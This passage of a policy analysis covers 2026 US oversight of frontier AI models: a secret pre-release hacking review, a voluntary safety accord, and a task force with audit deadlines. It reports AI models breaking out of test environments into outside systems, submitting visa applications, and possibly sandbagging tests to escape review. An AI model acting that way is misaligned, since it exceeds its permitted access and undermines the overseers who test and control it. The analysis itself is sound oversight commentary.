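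These are good reasons to check a model before its release and to limit the version with the fewest safeguards, but weaker reasons to withdraw Fable 5, which the government had helped to test, over a bypass that produced results available from older models. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A cyber lawyer told Bloomberg Government anonymously that AI companies have less reason to cooperate with government testers if the tests can lead to such drastic action.

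### Releases from August to December

The next major model, OpenAI's Astra, was more dangerous than GPT-5.6, but the government's role in its release was much less visible. On August 7 OpenAI said it was slowing work on the model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

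By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level. During testing, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had held back parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, as its own safety policy required. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

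OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited group of organisations in its Daybreak programme got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Unlike with GPT-5.6, OpenAI did not say that officials had asked for these limits or chosen the users.

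Officials had reviewed the model, however. Altman confirmed this in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and said the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." His remark is consistent with both the White House's account, in which companies cooperate because they see the value of testing, and the critics' account, in which they cooperate because they fear export controls. Only a refusal would show which account is right, and no leading American developer is known to have refused.

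Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security or biomedical work apply to the company's own verification programmes. No government hold on either model was publicly known by early December. Officials may well have tested both models before release, since Anthropic had promised in June to give them early access.

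## The unpublished review framework and the companies' safety accord

By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, two voluntary arrangements for frontier models were in place. One was the review framework that Trump ordered in June, under which federal agencies test a model's hacking ability before its release. Agencies completed the framework around the start of August, and the White House kept it from the public. The other was a one-page safety accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. Trump posted the accord on his social network.

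### The August framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The White House would not say who had seen the finished version or when companies would begin to use it.

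*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), by Gao Ya of the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, is the fullest account of the August 4 meeting and is written in Chinese. More than ten companies sent representatives to meet the staff of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the three companies that had reviewed the draft. People at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another one to settle details, so the framework may not have been quite final when the official called it that.

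Little is known about the framework's contents. The tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified. The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days, as the order provided. The one surprise was that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. Two people who attended said that Trump's advisers had told the companies the government would not, for now, test models with downloadable weights.

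Trump's order makes no such exception, because it defines a covered model by its hacking ability, regardless of how the developer distributes it. The exception is also hard to defend on security grounds. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it or improve its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the days before release are the last chance to catch a problem. Open-weight models are also not far behind, as Kimi K3 showed in July.

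There are better practical reasons for leaving out downloadable models. Chinese developers would probably have stayed out anyway, and American officials can download a Chinese model and test it without asking anyone. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had also campaigned against early restrictions on open models, arguing that they increase competition and help defenders. But none of these reasons explains why officials should not ask an American developer of a downloadable model for the same 30 days.

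Gao reported that Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick led the work together, and that the White House had not put any single department or official in charge of dealing with the companies. Lutnick's role was larger than under the order, which only required the other agencies to consult him. His June letter to Anthropic had shown that his department held the government's strongest legal tool.

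It is mostly unknown which models have been reviewed under the framework. The most likely is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out a month after the meeting. Sam Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed it, but not whether they did so under the new framework or under OpenAI's older agreement with CAISI. The government tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before the framework existed.

As of October 13, the White House had still not published the framework's text. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. An industry source had raised the question about foreign governments in response to the May draft of the order, and five months later it still had no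 public answer. The May draft had leaked in full, but only fragments of the framework had come out.

### The arguments over secrecy

Constantin points out that the tests and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. The White House hasn't released it. A good reason for keeping the tests and the threshold secret may not justify withholding the framework.

The case for keeping the tests secret is strong. As Hickok noted about the order, adversaries could learn from the tests what the government can detect. Attackers could also use a public threshold to estimate how good at hacking a model can be before the government reviews it, and so which models already on sale came closest to that level. And a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, escaping review without making the model any safer.

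The rest of the framework presumably deals with procedure, such as when the 30 days start, how officials must protect a model in their care and how trusted partners are chosen. Publishing these rules would reveal nothing about what the NSA can detect. Officials may have wanted to stay free to change the terms while they learned what worked. That is understandable in a new programme, but the critics dislike officials having that freedom.

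Their main objection is that nobody can check whether the government treats companies equally. Two companies might submit models in the same month and get the same scores. Officials could let one company go ahead after ten days, but keep the other's model for the full 30 and then ask that company to change its list of partners. The second company could not show that it had been treated worse, because it would not know its competitor's score and would have no public rules to judge the officials' decisions against. Congress and the press would know even less. There is some basis for this worry, because the government had scrutinised Anthropic's plans to widen access more closely than OpenAI's in the spring, and was fighting Anthropic in court.

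The White House confirmed that it would give details only to companies that attended the meeting. A start-up that builds a very capable model next year would first have to ask for rules that its largest competitors have had since August.

Publishing the procedure but classifying the tests would answer most of these objections with little loss of security. De Mooy had suggested much the same approach.

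Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House with a similar complaint. They asked for the specific standards officials used to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the June export controls on Anthropic. According to Gao, they wanted clear and transparent rules instead of changing directives, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law. Gao's article, published the day after the meeting, mentions no reply. Ten weeks later, the White House had still not published its review framework.

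Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that the framework was voluntary in practice. She told Yicai that it was a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. What happened to Anthropic in June supports her view.

### The accord of September 29

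The companies' accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came out of a meeting at the White House. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that reproduces most of the text, lists the people who signed with Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and, for OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, rather than Sam Altman.

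Microsoft is not on the list, though it had attended the August meeting and had its own testing agreement with CAISI. Amodei's signature is more surprising, because four days earlier a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of his company as a supply chain risk.

Each company promised to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They must deal with risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
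2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that problems are fixed.

Banks organise their risk management in a similar way, with one group running the controls, another checking them and the board overseeing both. But government examiners can also go into a bank and inspect the results, and the accord has no equivalent.

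The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The immediate cause was a series of accidents at the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording about hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models also reached beyond the test environment during tests. Meanwhile, Amodei and others were calling for slower development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI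 executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Neither Mascellino nor Basu traces the accord to Mythos Preview, and doing so would be a stretch. In April, officials feared what criminals or foreign governments might do with a model that was good at hacking. By September, the embarrassment was that models had broken into systems without being told to. Both problems get worse as models get better at hacking, but a company could solve one and still have the other.

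### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The phrase has no legal force, and a company could abandon the accord without breaking any law. A contract generally requires each side to give or promise something, and the government promised the companies nothing. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way of enforcing the accord.

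The accord could still matter in court indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has long treated false privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised an outside audit that never took place might face the same charge, and if it were publicly traded, its investors might also sue. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to prove false because nobody has defined the word. Trump did not seem to have the FTC in mind. When he listed the agencies that would go after misuse of the technology, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

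Companies also remain liable under ordinary law for the harm they do. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI, brought under a California law against computer intrusion, over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot use its models' autonomy as a defense. A ruling for them would probably give companies a stronger reason to contain their models than anything in the accord does.

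In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Suppose that, under the third layer, an auditor finds that a company's monitoring system misses a tenth of its agents' test runs. The auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to have the fault fixed. If the committee does nothing, the accord gives the auditor nobody else to tell. The company also chose the auditor, presumably pays it, and can choose a different one next year.

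Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute was more favourable, calling the accord in many ways a positive step while noting that it left other questions about frontier models unanswered (Londoño, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The best argument for his view is that the alternative to the accord was probably nothing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that an earlier House report on AI legislation had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology and that consensus was "elusive". No federal law required companies to hire an outside auditor, and six large ones had now promised to hire one.

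The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, still advising Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu read him as treating the matter as finished. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex, although the third part of the accord requires the companies to let somebody do roughly that.

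### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton is the chair. Ferguson is a vice chair, as are Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic.

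The task force first acted after another accident. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By October 15 the task force had adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This went further than the accord, in which the companies had not promised to report anything to the government.

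The accord had also contained no dates. On December 3 the six companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, met the task force and agreed to some. The White House published the list that evening, and Stan (2026) describes it in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee.

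Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting does strengthen it, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. Under the September text, nobody could have said when a company was late. The dates are also close enough that the companies cannot easily let the promise lapse.

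The deadlines mostly concern appointments and paperwork. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to measure a company against. They could help write the standards, but would then be checking their own work. Since the standards are internal to each company, there may be six different minimums.

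### How the two arrangements compare

| | Review framework | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above a secret threshold of hacking ability | The six signatories' frontier models, with no stated exception for downloadable ones |
| Risks covered | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems unprompted |
| Who checks | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models count | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board |
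| What is public | The June order, but not the framework (as of mid-October), the tests or the threshold | The text and the deadlines, but no promise to publish audit results |
| If a company fails to comply | No stated penalty, but officials have pointed to export controls | No penalty |

As written, the accord fills some of the gaps in the framework. It covers training, whereas the framework's 30-day period is counted back from a planned release to partners. The September accord was a response to incidents during testing, so a check shortly before release could easily have come too late. The accord also applies to downloadable models from Meta and Nvidia, which the government has chosen not to test for now. But its promise of controls "during deployment" means much less for these models, because the developer cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers.

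The framework's testers are more independent than the accord's because an NSA analyst does not depend on the developer for the next contract. The analyst may also know about attacks that no private auditor has seen. But the analyst looks only at hacking, and the government does not have to tell the public or even the developer what the tests found.

The framework and the accord also differ in what a company risks by refusing. A developer that declined a review might receive a letter from Lutnick like the one sent to Anthropic, as the head of export controls strongly implied in July. A signatory that has no auditor on January 1 faces some bad publicity and an unpleasant conversation with the task force. Officials could also use export controls against that company, but they would need to argue that its model endangered national security, and a missing auditor would be weak evidence of that.
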